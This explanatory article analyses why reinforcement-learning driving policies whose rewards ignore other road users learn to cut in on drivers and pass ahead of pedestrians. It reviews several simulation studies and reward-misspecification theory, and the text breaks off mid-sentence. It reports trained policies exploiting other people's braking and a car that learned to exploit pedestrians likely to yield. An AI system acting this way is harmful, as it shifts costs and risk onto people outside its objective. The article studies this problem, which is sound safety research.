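# Why driving policies trained by reinforcement learning become aggressive when the reward ignores other drivers

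## What is an aggressive driving policy, and how is one trained?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score for the outcome, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that bring higher scores. Researchers apply it to driving so that a car can learn to change lanes, join a motorway or cross a junction without anyone writing a rule for every situation. The training normally happens in simulation because the early attempts involve many crashes.

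The program ends up doing whatever scores well, so the choice of score matters a good deal. Designers commonly score a car on its own speed or progress and subtract something for a collision. Researchers have reported that cars trained this way squeeze into small gaps, so the drivers behind them have to brake. In this literature, the ego vehicle is the car that the program controls, and the surrounding vehicles are all the others near it, whether people or software drive them.

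### Learning from a score

*RACE-SM* (Poots, 2024), for example, used reinforcement learning to train an ego vehicle to join a two-lane highway from an on-ramp. Ten times a second, the program receives an observation, here a list of 14 numbers giving the speeds of the ego vehicle and its neighbours, the gaps between them, and the ego vehicle's position on the road. It then picks one of 14 actions: 13 accelerations from −3 to +3 m/s² in steps of 0.5, or a lane change. The policy is the learned rule that maps observations to actions, and here it is a small neural network.

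A traffic simulator called SUMO then moves every vehicle forward by a tenth of a second, with the surrounding vehicles following a fixed formula for keeping their distance from the car ahead. The simulator supplies the next observation, and with it comes the reward, the number that scores the step. The policy does not learn to maximise each reward separately. It learns to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

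return = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1. Poots set it at 0.99, so a reward ten seconds (100 steps) away counts about 37 per cent as much as the same reward now. Discounting makes early progress worth more than later progress, but avoiding a crash a few seconds ahead still increases the total discounted reward.

The policy learns to merge by trial and error, without demonstrations. It starts with more or less random actions, and the training algorithm adjusts it based on the results. Poots mainly used proximal policy optimisation, which makes an action more likely if it led to a higher return than the network had predicted for that situation, and less likely if the return was lower. The algorithm also limits how much any single batch of experience can change the policy. Training ran for 15 million steps, or about 417 hours of simulated driving, with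 20 copies of the road running at once to save time. In the run that Poots plots, the collision rate fluctuated at first, reached zero after 7.7 million steps and stayed there.

The underlying theory assumes that the observation contains everything the policy needs to make the best decision. Driving does not meet this assumption, as Poots acknowledges, because the 14 numbers in the observation do not include other drivers' intentions. The policy has to act on the speeds and gaps, and on any patterns it has learned in how nearby cars respond.

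### A reward with nobody else in it

The documentation of highway-env, an open-source driving simulator, contains about as plain a driving reward as one could write. highway-env's *Rewards* gives it as

R = a · (v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min) − b · collision

where v is the ego vehicle's speed, v_min and v_max are the ends of the range that earns credit, and "collision" is 1 if the ego vehicle has crashed and 0 otherwise. The weights a and b are for the designer to choose. In the default settings for highway-env's motorway task, the credited speeds run from 20 to 30 m/s, full speed earns 0.4 per step, a crash costs 1, and keeping to the right earns up to 0.1. Steps there last one second. Before the simulator rescales the total, then, two and a half seconds at 30 m/s instead of 20 are worth as much as the crash penalty, although a crash also ends the episode and with it all the reward that the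 car could still have earned.

The formula has no term for other drivers. If the ego vehicle pulls out and forces the driver behind to brake hard, R is the same as if that driver had not been disturbed. The policy does receive information about other cars. EnvPool, a software library that includes the same task, lists the observation as five numbers for each vehicle (whether it is present, and its position and speed along and across the road). The policy can therefore detect that a car behind is slowing down, but nothing in the reward ties its choice among the five actions in highway-env (move left, move right, go faster, go slower or do nothing) to the slowing car.

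The developers of highway-env deliberately kept the reward simple, preferring that sensible behaviour emerge from it. They call designing a reward that yields realistic driving "a challenging problem, that we do not address in this project". For example, they expect a policy to learn to keep a safe following distance without being directly rewarded for it, because the car in front could brake at any time and a collision is heavily penalized. This reasoning is sound for the gap in front, but it applies only weakly to the gap behind, where the other driver does the braking.

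Other simulators have similar default rewards. MetaDrive's, described in *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, adds up the distance gained along the lane, the car's speed as a fraction of 80 km/h, and a one-off amount at the end of the episode. Researchers often write richer rewards. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) sorted reward terms into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Some of the safety and rule terms concern other people, such as a penalty for following too closely or a reward for respecting right of way. The comfort terms mostly concern the ego vehicle's passengers, with penalties for its hard acceleration or jerky steering, and nine of the reviewed publications had no comfort term. The simplest safety term was a fixed penalty for a collision, and the reviewers point out that with that alone,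 a near-collision scores the same as a safe pass.

Leaving other drivers out of the reward is a design choice, and another task in the same simulator includes them. In highway-env's *Merge* task, the ego vehicle is already on the main road while others join from a ramp, and the reward includes a penalty when a joining vehicle is moving slowly. The developers call this an "altruistic penalty" in the source code.

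### What makes driving aggressive

Aggressive driving is driving that makes progress by taking small gaps or by making others brake or swerve, whether or not a collision follows. The definition is based on effects on other people. Motive would be a poor test because a neural network does not get angry, and so would the ego vehicle's speed, since a car can drive fast on an empty road without affecting anyone.

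Assertive driving differs from aggressive driving, although the two can feel alike to a passenger. An assertive driver accelerates firmly down the ramp and merges without hesitation into a gap large enough that drivers behind barely have to adjust. Firm acceleration often makes a merge easier for others because it brings the car closer to the speed of the traffic it is joining.

Crash counts are a bad proxy for aggression. Early in training, a policy crashes constantly because it cannot yet drive, not because it is aggressive. A finished policy can be aggressive and almost never crash if other drivers keep getting out of its way. When Poots trained a version on the ego vehicle's interests alone, it collided once in 100 test merges, but a vehicle braked hard in nine of the merges. Poots attributes most of the near misses to the policy's tendency to merge in front of faster vehicles from a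 poor position in the gap.

A car that crawls down the ramp and joins at half the speed of the traffic also makes other drivers brake. This driving is timid rather than aggressive, because the definition requires that the car "gains progress," and this one doesn't. Measurements of the car behind are not always enough to distinguish timid from aggressive driving, so one also has to look at what the ego vehicle was doing.

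### One merge in numbers

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and moves into a lane where a follower is approaching at 28 m/s (about 101 km/h). The two cars are 12 m apart when the ego vehicle's front wheel touches the lane marking. This distance is the gap, the simplest of the measures. The follower covers it in 0.43 seconds.

Time to collision takes the speeds into account. It is the time until the cars would touch if they shared a path and neither changed speed. It equals the gap divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, here 12 / (28 − 20) = 1.5 seconds. Traffic engineers have used it since the 1970s, and Poots treats anything under 10 seconds as a sign of aggressive merging. It needs to be read together with the gap, because if both cars were doing 28 m/s, the gap would not be closing and the time to collision would be infinite, even with only 3 m between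 the bumpers.

Imposed braking is the deceleration that another driver needs because of what the ego vehicle did. If the ego vehicle holds its speed, the smallest constant deceleration that avoids contact is the closing speed squared divided by twice the gap. Criticality Metrics' *Required Longitudinal Acceleration* lists this quantity as "Deceleration Rate To Avoid Crash". For this merge, it is 8² / (2 × 12) = 2.7 m/s², which would close the gap completely just as the speeds matched. To keep a 2 m margin, the follower can use only 10 m of the gap and must brake at 8² / (2 × 10) = 3.2 m/s².

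Both figures assume that the follower brakes instantly, which no human does. A delay of 0.4 seconds uses up 3.2 m of the gap, and the follower must then brake at 4.7 m/s² to keep the same 2 m margin. After a full second, only 4 m remain. Avoiding contact then takes 8 m/s², an emergency stop, and keeping the margin takes 16 m/s², which is beyond an ordinary car. Each 1 m/s² of acceleration by the ego vehicle reduces the braking the follower needs by 1 m/s². If the follower would have slowed anyway for a queue ahead, the ego vehicle did not cause that part of the braking. A courtesy term builds such a baseline into the reward: it penalizes the ego vehicle for leaving another driver worse off than in a stated comparison case.

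The last common measure is a count of conflicts. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) built software to find conflicts in simulated traffic, and its *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)* (2008) defines a conflict as two vehicles on a collision course where one must take evasive action. Elsewhere, FHWA gives the example of a car that cuts abruptly across two lanes, so that another has to slow down. Poots instead counts a conflict whenever at least one party brakes hard. Because definitions differ, conflict counts from different papers are hard to compare. The count also doesn't show who imposed on whom. In another version of Poots's policy, trained only on the interests of the surrounding vehicles, the ego vehicle did the hard braking in four of the seven conflicts.

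How bad is a merge that demands 3.2 m/s² of the driver behind? Regulators have drawn a line that helps to place it. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018) covers, among other things, systems that carry out a lane change once the driver has switched on the indicator. Such a system must call off the manoeuvre if the situation is critical, which means that the approaching vehicle would have to brake harder than 3 m/s², starting 0.4 seconds after the lane change begins, to stay at least one second of the ego vehicle's travel behind it. The regulation turns this into a minimum distance:

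S = (v_rear − v_ego) · 0.4 + (v_rear − v_ego)² / (2 · 3) + v_ego · 1

For the merge above, the terms are 3.2 m, 10.7 m and 20 m, which add up to about 33.9 m. The ego vehicle had 12 m, well short of that. The earlier figure of 3.2 m/s² can't be compared directly with the limit of 3 m/s², because the United Nations formula includes a delay and leaves the follower 20 m of room at the end, where the earlier calculation left 2 m. The cars were already closer than 20 m when the manoeuvre began, so no amount of braking by the follower could have made this merge acceptable.

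In an assertive version that passes, the ego vehicle accelerates to 27 m/s on the ramp and joins 30 m ahead of the same follower. The required distance falls to 27.6 m, the time to collision is 30 seconds, and the follower barely has to ease off the accelerator.

The limit is cautious. It applies to a particular kind of driver assistance on divided roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, and a research policy in a simulator does not have to meet it. Germany objected, in a proposal since superseded, that the formula requires gaps that do not usually occur in some traffic conditions (GlobalAutoRegs). Regulators later adopted a supplement with a tolerance factor for critical situations (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R79*, 2021). So a merge at 30 m in heavy traffic might fail the 2018 test without seeming rude to anyone, but a merge at 12 m with this difference in speed probably would seem rude.

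### How much weight to give the other driver

The measures so far describe what a policy does. Researchers also want a way to state how far its reward takes others into account, and many have borrowed one from social psychology. Social value orientation (SVO) describes how a person divides rewards between themselves and somebody else, and it takes the form of an angle, φ. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, write the resulting utility as

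utility = cos φ · (own reward) + sin φ · (other's reward)

The angle can take any value in a range, but some points on it have names. To see their effect, suppose that merging now is worth 1 to the ego vehicle and −1.5 to the follower, and that waiting is worth 0 to both. (These numbers are invented for the illustration.)

| Orientation | φ | Weight on own reward | Weight on other's reward | Utility of merging now |
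|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | −45° | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1.77 |
| Individualistic | 0° | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Prosocial | 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | −0.35 |
| Altruistic | 90° | 0 | 1 | −1.50 |

The competitive and individualistic drivers merge, and the other two wait. With these numbers, the choice changes from merging to waiting at about 34°. If the follower lost only 0.5, the prosocial driver would merge too, so a prosocial policy will still take gaps when the loss to others is small.

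People fall at different points on this scale. Schwarting and colleagues cite psychological studies in which roughly 40 per cent of people are individualistic and 50 per cent prosocial. They also estimated the angle for drivers recorded on US Highway 101 and found that merging drivers were more competitive than the rest. Their system used these estimates to predict what human drivers would do next and plan around them.

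Poots put the angle φ directly into a reward for reinforcement learning. A crash brings a penalty of 20 whatever the angle. Otherwise, the reward weights the ego vehicle's utility by cos φ and the surrounding vehicles' utility by sin φ. The ego vehicle's utility rises with its speed and falls if it is going faster than the car it will follow. There is no obviously right way to define the surrounding vehicles' utility. Poots bases it on the size of the gap that the ego vehicle chooses, how near the middle of the gap it sits, and whether it is slower than the car behind. A policy trained on these measures will be considerate only to the extent that they reflect the other drivers' interests.

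At φ = 0 the second utility drops out, so the reward depends only on the policy's own utility. The bare speed-and-collision formula also corresponds to φ = 0. In both cases, the follower's braking doesn't change the reward. At a negative angle, the policy would gain from the follower's loss.

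## What have experiments found when the reward leaves other drivers out?

Many researchers have trained driving policies on purely self-interested rewards, but few measured how those policies affected other people. Poots, reviewing earlier work on motorway merging, lists several policies whose rewards covered only the ego vehicle's goals. Wu and colleagues trained one that merged without a collision in simulated traffic, and Triest and colleagues trained one with a collision rate of 4.2 per cent on recorded traffic. Neither collision rate measures how hard other drivers had to brake. A useful experiment compares at least two policies, one of which has a reward that ignores other people, and records how each policy affects the people around it. At least four research groups have run experiments close to this, all mainly or entirely in simulation.

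### A default policy harsher than the competitive one

*Multi-behavior Learning for Socially Compatible Autonomous Driving* (Jayawardana et al., 2023) reports that, on a simulated highway, a baseline policy that took no account of other drivers' interests drove more aggressively than a policy trained to be competitive. This is unexpected, since only a competitive policy gains from another driver's loss.

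The team used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour, to estimate human drivers' preferences from recordings of real driving. They then combined a driver's own preferences with those of others at four SVO settings (altruistic, prosocial, individualistic and competitive) and trained a single policy that could drive in all four styles. The baseline was a default deep Q-network (DQN), an algorithm that estimates the return from each available action and picks the action with the highest estimate. The team compared the policies' success rates, their impact on braking and speed, and how often they came close to the vehicles in front and behind. The socially compatible policies collided less often than the baseline.

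This is hard to explain if the policies differed only in how their rewards counted other drivers. If both rewards gave the same weight to the policy's own progress, the competitive policy would take every gap that the indifferent one took, because the follower's loss would only add to its score. It would also take some further gaps that brought it little progress.

A more likely explanation is that the baseline also lacked the preferences learned from human data. Jayawardana and colleagues describe it only as the default DQN implementation, without social compatibility. If it kept an ordinary simulator reward like highway-env's, a gap of two metres earned the same reward as a gap of forty. The selfish half of the competitive policy's reward, however, was learned from human driving. Even selfish drivers tend not to follow a lorry that closely, and a reward inferred from their driving would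 probably reflect that.

At least two things therefore changed at once. The individualistic policy is a better control than the baseline because it has the same learned preferences and training method as the prosocial policy and differs only in giving other drivers no weight. Comparing it with the prosocial policy would measure the effect of ignoring other drivers, while comparing it with the baseline would mostly measure the effect of replacing a bare reward with one based on human preferences.

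The paper concludes that policies without social compatibility tend to become "dangerously competitive". That may be right, but the comparison with the baseline supports only a claim about one default reward. The baseline also had a higher collision rate. Since the task was to drive without collisions, some of the harsh driving may have come from a policy that had not learned the task well.

### Merging with only the weighting changed

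Poots ran a cleaner comparison of merging in the SUMO simulator, which kept the reward terms the same and changed only the angle φ, from 0° (selfish) to 45° (prosocial) to 90° (altruistic). Each trained policy then made 100 merges in medium traffic.

| Result in 100 merges | φ = 0 | φ = 45° | φ = 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflicts (hard braking by at least one party) | 9 | 2 | 7 |
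| Average speed at the merge | 21.4 m/s | 24.1 m/s | 24.7 m/s |
| Time to collision under 10 s, vehicle behind | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Time to collision under 10 s, vehicle ahead | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Badly off-centre in the gap | 19 | 6 | 36 |

The two rows on time to collision are the most informative. The selfish policy never closed quickly on the vehicle ahead, but in five merges the vehicle behind was closing quickly on it. The altruistic policy had the opposite pattern, with nine risky approaches to the vehicle ahead and none from behind. This fits their rewards, since the selfish policy's reward penalises closing on the vehicle ahead but not holding up the vehicle behind, and the altruistic policy's reward does the reverse.

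More surprisingly, the selfish policy merged at the lowest speed. The traffic travelled at about 26 m/s, and the ego vehicle was on average nearly 17 km/h slower when it joined. It had enough room to match the traffic's speed. The ramp and merging lane were 275 m long in total, and the vehicle entered the ramp at 13 m/s, so at its full acceleration of 3 m/s² it could have reached 26 m/s in about 85 m.

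The weights in the reward offer a better explanation. When the vehicles ahead and behind are both faster than the ego vehicle, an extra 1 m/s adds 1/13, or about 0.08, to the selfish policy's reward. At φ = 45° it adds about 0.49, six times as much, because the reward then also counts the shortfall against the car behind, at 8/13 for each 1 m/s. So the main incentive to get up to speed came from the part of the reward for other drivers, and setting φ to 0 removed it.

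Poots calls the selfish policy aggressive, but the averages cannot show whether it was aggressive or timid. The poor gap positions and the merges in front of faster vehicles suggest a car that took an early gap when it could have waited for a better one, though a timid car could produce similar figures. Telling the two apart would require knowing where along the lane each merge took place and whether a larger gap was on its way. A larger gap probably was on its way quite often, since at 810 vehicles an hour in the right-hand lane, cars pass about every 4.4 seconds and are about 115 m apart on average.

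The sample is small, so these differences could be due to chance. The selfish policy had nine conflicts and the prosocial policy had two. If both were equally likely to cause hard braking, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6 times in 100 (p ≈ 0.06 by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts). The evidence for a difference between the prosocial and altruistic policies, which had two and seven conflicts, is weaker (p ≈ 0.17).

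Gap position gives a clearer statistical result, with 19 against 6 at p ≈ 0.01. But the prosocial reward includes a term for staying in the middle of the gap, so the measure partly tests whether the policy learned what it was rewarded for. The definition is also doubtful, because Poots counts cases where the car is more than half the gap's size from its middle, which would put the car outside the gap. The counts may still rank the three policies correctly.

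These tests also treat variation among the 100 merges as the only source of uncertainty. Two networks trained on the same reward can drive differently, because training starts from random settings and depends on which situations come up. Poots reports results for one policy at each angle, so the sample for judging what a selfish reward tends to produce is closer to one than to 100. Poots ran further tests only on the prosocial policy. Its conflicts rose from two to five in heavier traffic (1,013 vehicles an hour), but there is no selfish result for comparison.

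### Cars that do not wait for pedestrians

A car's choice is easier to see with one pedestrian than with a stream of traffic, because either the car or the pedestrian goes first. *Human-centric Autonomous Driving in an AV-Pedestrian Interactive Environment Using SVO* (Crosato, Wei and colleagues, 2021) studied one car and one simulated pedestrian on a straight road. The car had 30 m to cover and controlled only its acceleration. The pedestrian set out to cross in 90 per cent of episodes, following the standard "social forces" model, in which a goal pulls a walker forward and obstacles push the walker away.

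The car's own reward was +30 for reaching its goal, −30 for hitting the pedestrian, and a running amount for forward speed. The pedestrian's reward was proportional to walking speed and counted only while the pedestrian was crossing in front of the car. Crosato and colleagues weighted the car's reward by cos φ and the pedestrian's by sin φ. They used the soft actor-critic (SAC) algorithm to train nine policies, with φ from 0° to 80° in steps of 10°, and tested each policy on the same 100 episodes.

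None of the nine policies hit anyone, but they differed greatly in who had to wait. At 0°, the car took about as long to finish when the pedestrian wanted to cross as when the pedestrian was only walking along the pavement, because it occupied the lane before the pedestrian could start crossing. In one plotted episode, the car reached its goal before the pedestrian had stepped off the kerb. At 80°, with the same starting positions, the car stopped almost at once and the pedestrian got across. The smallest distance between car and pedestrian also tended to grow with the angle.

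Behaviour changed noticeably only from about 30° upwards, so giving the pedestrian's interests a little weight made hardly any difference. The 30° figure depends on how the designers scaled the two rewards against each other, so it has no wider meaning. Around 50°, the car's acceleration oscillated, the simulated pedestrian hesitated too, and the two sometimes reached an impasse. A somewhat considerate policy could therefore be harder to deal with than a selfish one that clearly would not stop.

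Crosato and colleagues describe the 0° car as behaving "very aggressively". Whether an observer would agree depends on the road. Driving through imposes on pedestrians where they have priority, but on an open stretch of road most drivers routinely pass a person waiting at the kerb. The simulation has no priority rule, so it shows that the selfish policy went first whenever it could, but not that it drove badly. The comparison also has a small flaw because cos φ multiplies all of the car's own reward, including the collision penalty, which shrinks from 30 to about 5 at 80°. Poots avoided this by keeping the penalty fixed at every angle.

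In follow-up work, the team made the pedestrian respond more directly to the car. Crosato, Shum and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation*, gave the pedestrian a number between 0 and 1 for willingness to cross, updated at every step:

new willingness = α · (old willingness) + (1 − α) · (fresh judgement)

The fresh judgement depends on the pedestrian's time advantage over the car and on how strongly the car seems to be accelerating. The constant α makes the pedestrian change their mind gradually. In this model, the car can influence the decision through its movements. Crosato and colleagues report that the trained policies learned to do this, and could hinder or help a crossing by changing the car's acceleration. They report driving styles from egoistic to prosocial "without affecting pedestrian safety".

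*Deep Learning for Social-Aware Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (Crosato, 2023), a doctoral thesis that covers the same experiments, gives the most telling example. It compares how the selfish 0° policy behaves with a pedestrian who has noticed the car and with one who has not, from identical starting positions. Crosato concludes that the policy could distinguish "exploitable pedestrian behaviours from hazardous ones", meaning that the car responded to whether the person was likely to give way. The evidence consists of a few plotted trajectories, so it shows that the behaviour occurred but not how often.

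In the thesis, the cars' behaviour also depended on the training algorithm, so the reward can't explain all of it. Crosato trained policies with both SAC and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that Poots used. The SAC cars stopped 30 per cent earlier and kept 1.5 m further from pedestrians, a large difference for someone on foot, while the PPO cars accelerated and braked about 20 per cent more smoothly.

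### High scores and poor coordination

The most recent comparison uses pedestrian models learned from people instead of hand-written ones. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 96 volunteers played 3,456 rounds of a game in which one player controlled a car, the other controlled a pedestrian, and their paths crossed. Each player started with 50 points and lost points while accelerating or braking. Whoever passed first gained 50. A collision set the car player's score to −100 and the pedestrian player's to −150.

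Yang and colleagues then trained two policies with PPO for 256,000 steps each. The task-only learner's reward covered its own progress, its own expected and final score, the predicted chance of a collision, and small penalties for changing speed. The other learner's reward added three social terms: the players' expected combined score, a penalty when the outcome stayed uncertain for too long, and a penalty when the two players' SVO angles, estimated from their movements, did not add up to 90°. At that sum, one player presses on and the other yields. The opponents during training were fixed models, some copied from the human players and some from a large language model playing the game.

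By the end of training, the estimated collision probability was around 0.15 for the task-only learner and around 0.05 for the socially trained one. The two players' SVO angles summed to 75° with the task-only learner and 90° with the socially trained one. A sum below 90° means the players tended to race each other. The opponent also contributed to this sum, and the socially trained learner had an advantage because its reward included it.

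The scores from actual games are better evidence because neither policy could improve them just by satisfying a special reward term. Yang and colleagues ran a tournament of ten policies, with 1,000 games per pairing. The task-only learner's own score was fairly high, but the combined score of the two players was notably low. They infer that it did well "at the expense of its opponent". The socially trained learner came first on both measures.

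The task-only learner seems to have been both aggressive and badly coordinated. Without a collision, the two players' scores add up to at most 150 points, and pushing ahead only moves the 50-point bonus from one player to the other. A low total must therefore come from wasted braking and accelerating, or from crashes, which bring the total down to −250. A crash also lowers the learner's own score by at least 100 points, so a policy that crashed fairly often and still scored well was probably aggressive enough to win the bonus in a large share of its other games.

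The task-only learner failed to coordinate with opponents who would not back down. When it drove the car against a model of the language model's untutored play, both players averaged close to zero. If its successful games brought between 50 and 100 points each, that average means it crashed in roughly a third to a half of its games, which is too many even for a driver that cares only about itself. The socially trained learner also beat it on individual score, the one thing its reward was supposed to maximise. The task-only policy was therefore not very good at pursuing its own interests, and a better-trained selfish policy might have driven differently.

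The comparison with the control also fails to isolate the effect of the social norms, although Yang and colleagues say it does, because they tuned the two rewards separately. The socially trained learner ended up with twice the control's weight on collision probability (0.030 against 0.015) and less weight on progress (0.025 against 0.035). Those changes alone would make a policy more careful. A third learner, with the safer weights and no social terms, would have shown how much of the improvement came from the norms.

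### How far the agreement goes

In all four sets of experiments, the policy that ignored other drivers imposed more on them than at least one policy that took them into account. This agreement carries some weight because the roads, algorithms and measures differ, but the results are not fully independent. Each group was proposing a socially aware reward and needed a selfish policy to compare it with, so it had little reason to look for a selfish reward that produced considerate driving. Poots also modelled the merging reward on Crosato's.

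Training ten networks for each reward would show whether selfish and prosocial driving differ more than selfish networks differ from one another. This would take little computing power, since Poots trained on an ordinary workstation. A stronger experiment would also score policies on something that neither reward included, such as how hard they make the second or third vehicle behind them brake.

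The simulated humans are a limitation that extra runs would not fix. The drivers behind Poots's car followed a formula, and three-quarters of those in the right-hand lane were set to cooperate with a merging vehicle. Crosato's pedestrians moved according to equations. Yang and colleagues tested some of their policies against live volunteers, but those policies imitated a language model's play and did not include the two reinforcement learners. Real people might fare worse than simulated ones because they react more slowly. They might also spot an aggressive car early and leave it room, or refuse to let it in.

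The last possibility matters for the explanation as well as for safety. Poots and Crosato varied the reward but kept the same kind of simulated people, so their results show that the reward makes a difference when people behave that way. The 0° car in Crosato's simulation went first because going first worked. The same reward might have produced a more patient car if the pedestrians had stepped out regardless.

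## Why does indifference to other drivers turn into cutting in on them?

A policy whose reward ignores other drivers learns to cut in on them because road space is scarce, other drivers brake to avoid a crash, and trial and error reinforces any manoeuvre that increases the reward, even one that works only because somebody else braked. The omission alone does not explain small gaps and hard braking, since the reward does not favour disturbing other drivers. The policy might leave the driver behind undisturbed by accident, and on an empty road it has nobody to disturb.

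### A cost that the policy does not pay

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) describe a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. It will probably knock over a vase in its path, because breaking the vase does not reduce its reward. They argue that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment gives the rest no weight, so a system that optimises it may cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage" in its task.

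The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), describes "omitting something from the objective that you do actually care about" as a common mistake. A driving reward can omit many such things. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists outcomes that a driving reward might have to count, including effects on people in other cars, pedestrians, cyclists, the body that maintains the road, and the climate. One of the paper's eight checks for a flawed reward is to look for missing outcomes.

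Leaving other drivers out of the reward doesn't always harm them. Amodei and colleagues point out that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. For example, firm acceleration makes merging easier for the driver behind.

Indifference to other drivers becomes a problem when drivers' interests conflict, and on a busy road they compete for space. If drivers keep two seconds apart, a lane carries at most 1,800 vehicles an hour. A car that joins a full lane delays everyone behind it by about two seconds, until a larger gap absorbs the delay. Drivers compete less for space in lighter traffic, as in Poots's merging tests.

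The other drivers' reactions matter just as much. In the merge from the opening section, with a faster follower 12 m behind, the cars would touch after 1.5 seconds if neither changed speed. Normally the follower brakes to prevent this, so the ego vehicle gets the place in the lane without having to make the merge safe itself.

### The merge as a calculation

Assigning payoffs to this merge shows when a selfish policy would cut in and a more considerate one would wait. The numbers are invented, and each unit represents one second of travel time. Suppose the next comfortable gap is four seconds away, so going first is worth 4 to the ego vehicle. If it cuts in, the follower loses 2 from the delay and 4 from the jolt of braking hard. In a crash, each driver loses 2,000, equivalent to about 33 minutes of travel.

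| What happens | Ego vehicle | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| The ego vehicle waits | 0 | 0 |
| It cuts in and the follower brakes in time | +4 | −6 |
| It cuts in and the cars crash | −2,000 | −2,000 |

If the follower fails to brake in time once in 1,000 such merges, cutting in is worth 0.999 · 4 − 0.001 · 2,000, or about +2, to the ego vehicle. The follower's expected loss is about 8. A policy that maximises only the ego vehicle's payoff therefore cuts in, while one that maximises the sum of both drivers' payoffs waits, because cutting in would bring that sum to about −6.

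The same reasoning gives the whole range of cases in which the two policies part ways. Write g for the gain from going first, c for the follower's cost of braking, K and F for what a crash costs the ego vehicle and the follower, and p for the probability of a crash. The selfish policy cuts in if (1 − p) · g is more than p · K. The policy that counts both drivers cuts in only if (1 − p) · (g − c) is more than p · (K + F). They therefore disagree when

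o · K < g < c + o · (K + F), where o = p / (1 − p)

With the numbers above, the two policies act differently when the gain is between about 2 and 10 seconds. For a gain of one second, both wait. For a gain of fifteen, perhaps because the merging lane is about to end, both cut in and make the follower brake. Giving the follower less than full weight lowers the upper end of this range. In social value orientation, the follower's weight relative to the ego vehicle's is tan φ, so at φ = 20° the upper end drops from 10 seconds to about 4.9.

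The crash probability has the largest effect on the selfish policy. If the drivers behind braked in time in only 99 merges out of 100, the policy would not cut in for a gain of less than about 20 seconds. If they always braked in time, it would cut in for any gain, however small. This is the "tiny advantage" that Amodei and colleagues describe. A selfish policy therefore becomes more aggressive as the drivers around it become more dependable, even if its reward stays the same.

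The calculation assumes that the follower loses nothing if the ego vehicle waits, which is true only if a larger gap is coming. In a full lane, some driver loses about two seconds wherever the ego vehicle joins. A considerate policy can then avoid the hard braking but not the delay.

### How far a general theorem applies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that, under certain conditions, optimising an incomplete objective for long enough makes matters worse without limit.

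Their model describes the world by L numbers, called attributes, such as the quality and diversity of the posts on a social network. A person's utility U rises with every attribute. A constraint, C ≤ 0, limits which combinations are possible, and C also rises with every attribute, so at the limit, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. A robot receives a proxy objective that rises with only some of the attributes, and it changes the world to make the proxy as high as possible.

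If this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its floor. If a missing attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the room this frees under the constraint to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. That would increase the proxy, so the process could not have settled.

Ending at the floor may be tolerable if the floor is high. The main theorem therefore adds two conditions. For any level of utility u, the states that are both possible and at least as good as u must form a compact set, which loosely means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. At least one missing attribute must also have a low enough floor. Optimisation then brings utility down to u or below, however low u is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that compactness is necessary for this guarantee as well as sufficient.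 Given two technical assumptions, the set is compact if returns diminish, meaning that the value of an extra unit of any attribute, relative to the resources it uses, shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

Driving only partly meets these conditions. We can take the attributes to be the ego vehicle's progress and safety and the following driver's comfort and safety, with only the ego vehicle's attributes in the reward.

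The theorem assumes that the ego vehicle can always gain something by making the follower worse off. This is true while the two cars compete for a gap, but not once the ego vehicle is in the lane and at its target speed, because making the follower brake harder would then gain it nothing. The theorem also assumes that the proxy keeps rising with every attribute it counts. Highway-env's default reward violates this assumption because it stops increasing with speed above 30 m/s.

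The condition on floors is harder to judge. A follower's worst outcomes mostly involve hitting the ego vehicle, and a collision penalty covers those. But a follower can also swerve into a barrier without touching the ego vehicle, and the reward does not limit that loss. Complete optimisation is not guaranteed, because training may stop before the policy reaches an optimum. Some researchers regard stopping early as a remedy, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) includes Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work among discussions of limiting optimisation power.

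In the experiments, selfish driving policies impose on others when doing so increases their own reward. The results do not suggest that these policies become arbitrarily harmful, and the theorem does not prove that they must. The one-step trade in the proof is useful for understanding driving because it shows that a good enough optimiser will impose a loss on the follower whenever that gains the ego vehicle some progress. In the merge calculation, it does so for almost any gain once the crash risk is close to zero.

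One remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse also works poorly on roads. They show that a robot does no harm if it holds constant every attribute missing from its reward, though they expect this to be hard to achieve. A car that followed this rule could never join a full lane, because another driver would have to make room.

### A planner that counted on people to brake

The argument so far requires only an optimiser and a follower who reacts. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) tested that combination in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, without using reinforcement learning to train the car's behaviour. Their car used a planner that calculated the best actions given a model of how a human driver responds. They built the model by inferring a reward function from human driving recorded in a simulator, and assumed that the human would choose whatever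 scored best on it.

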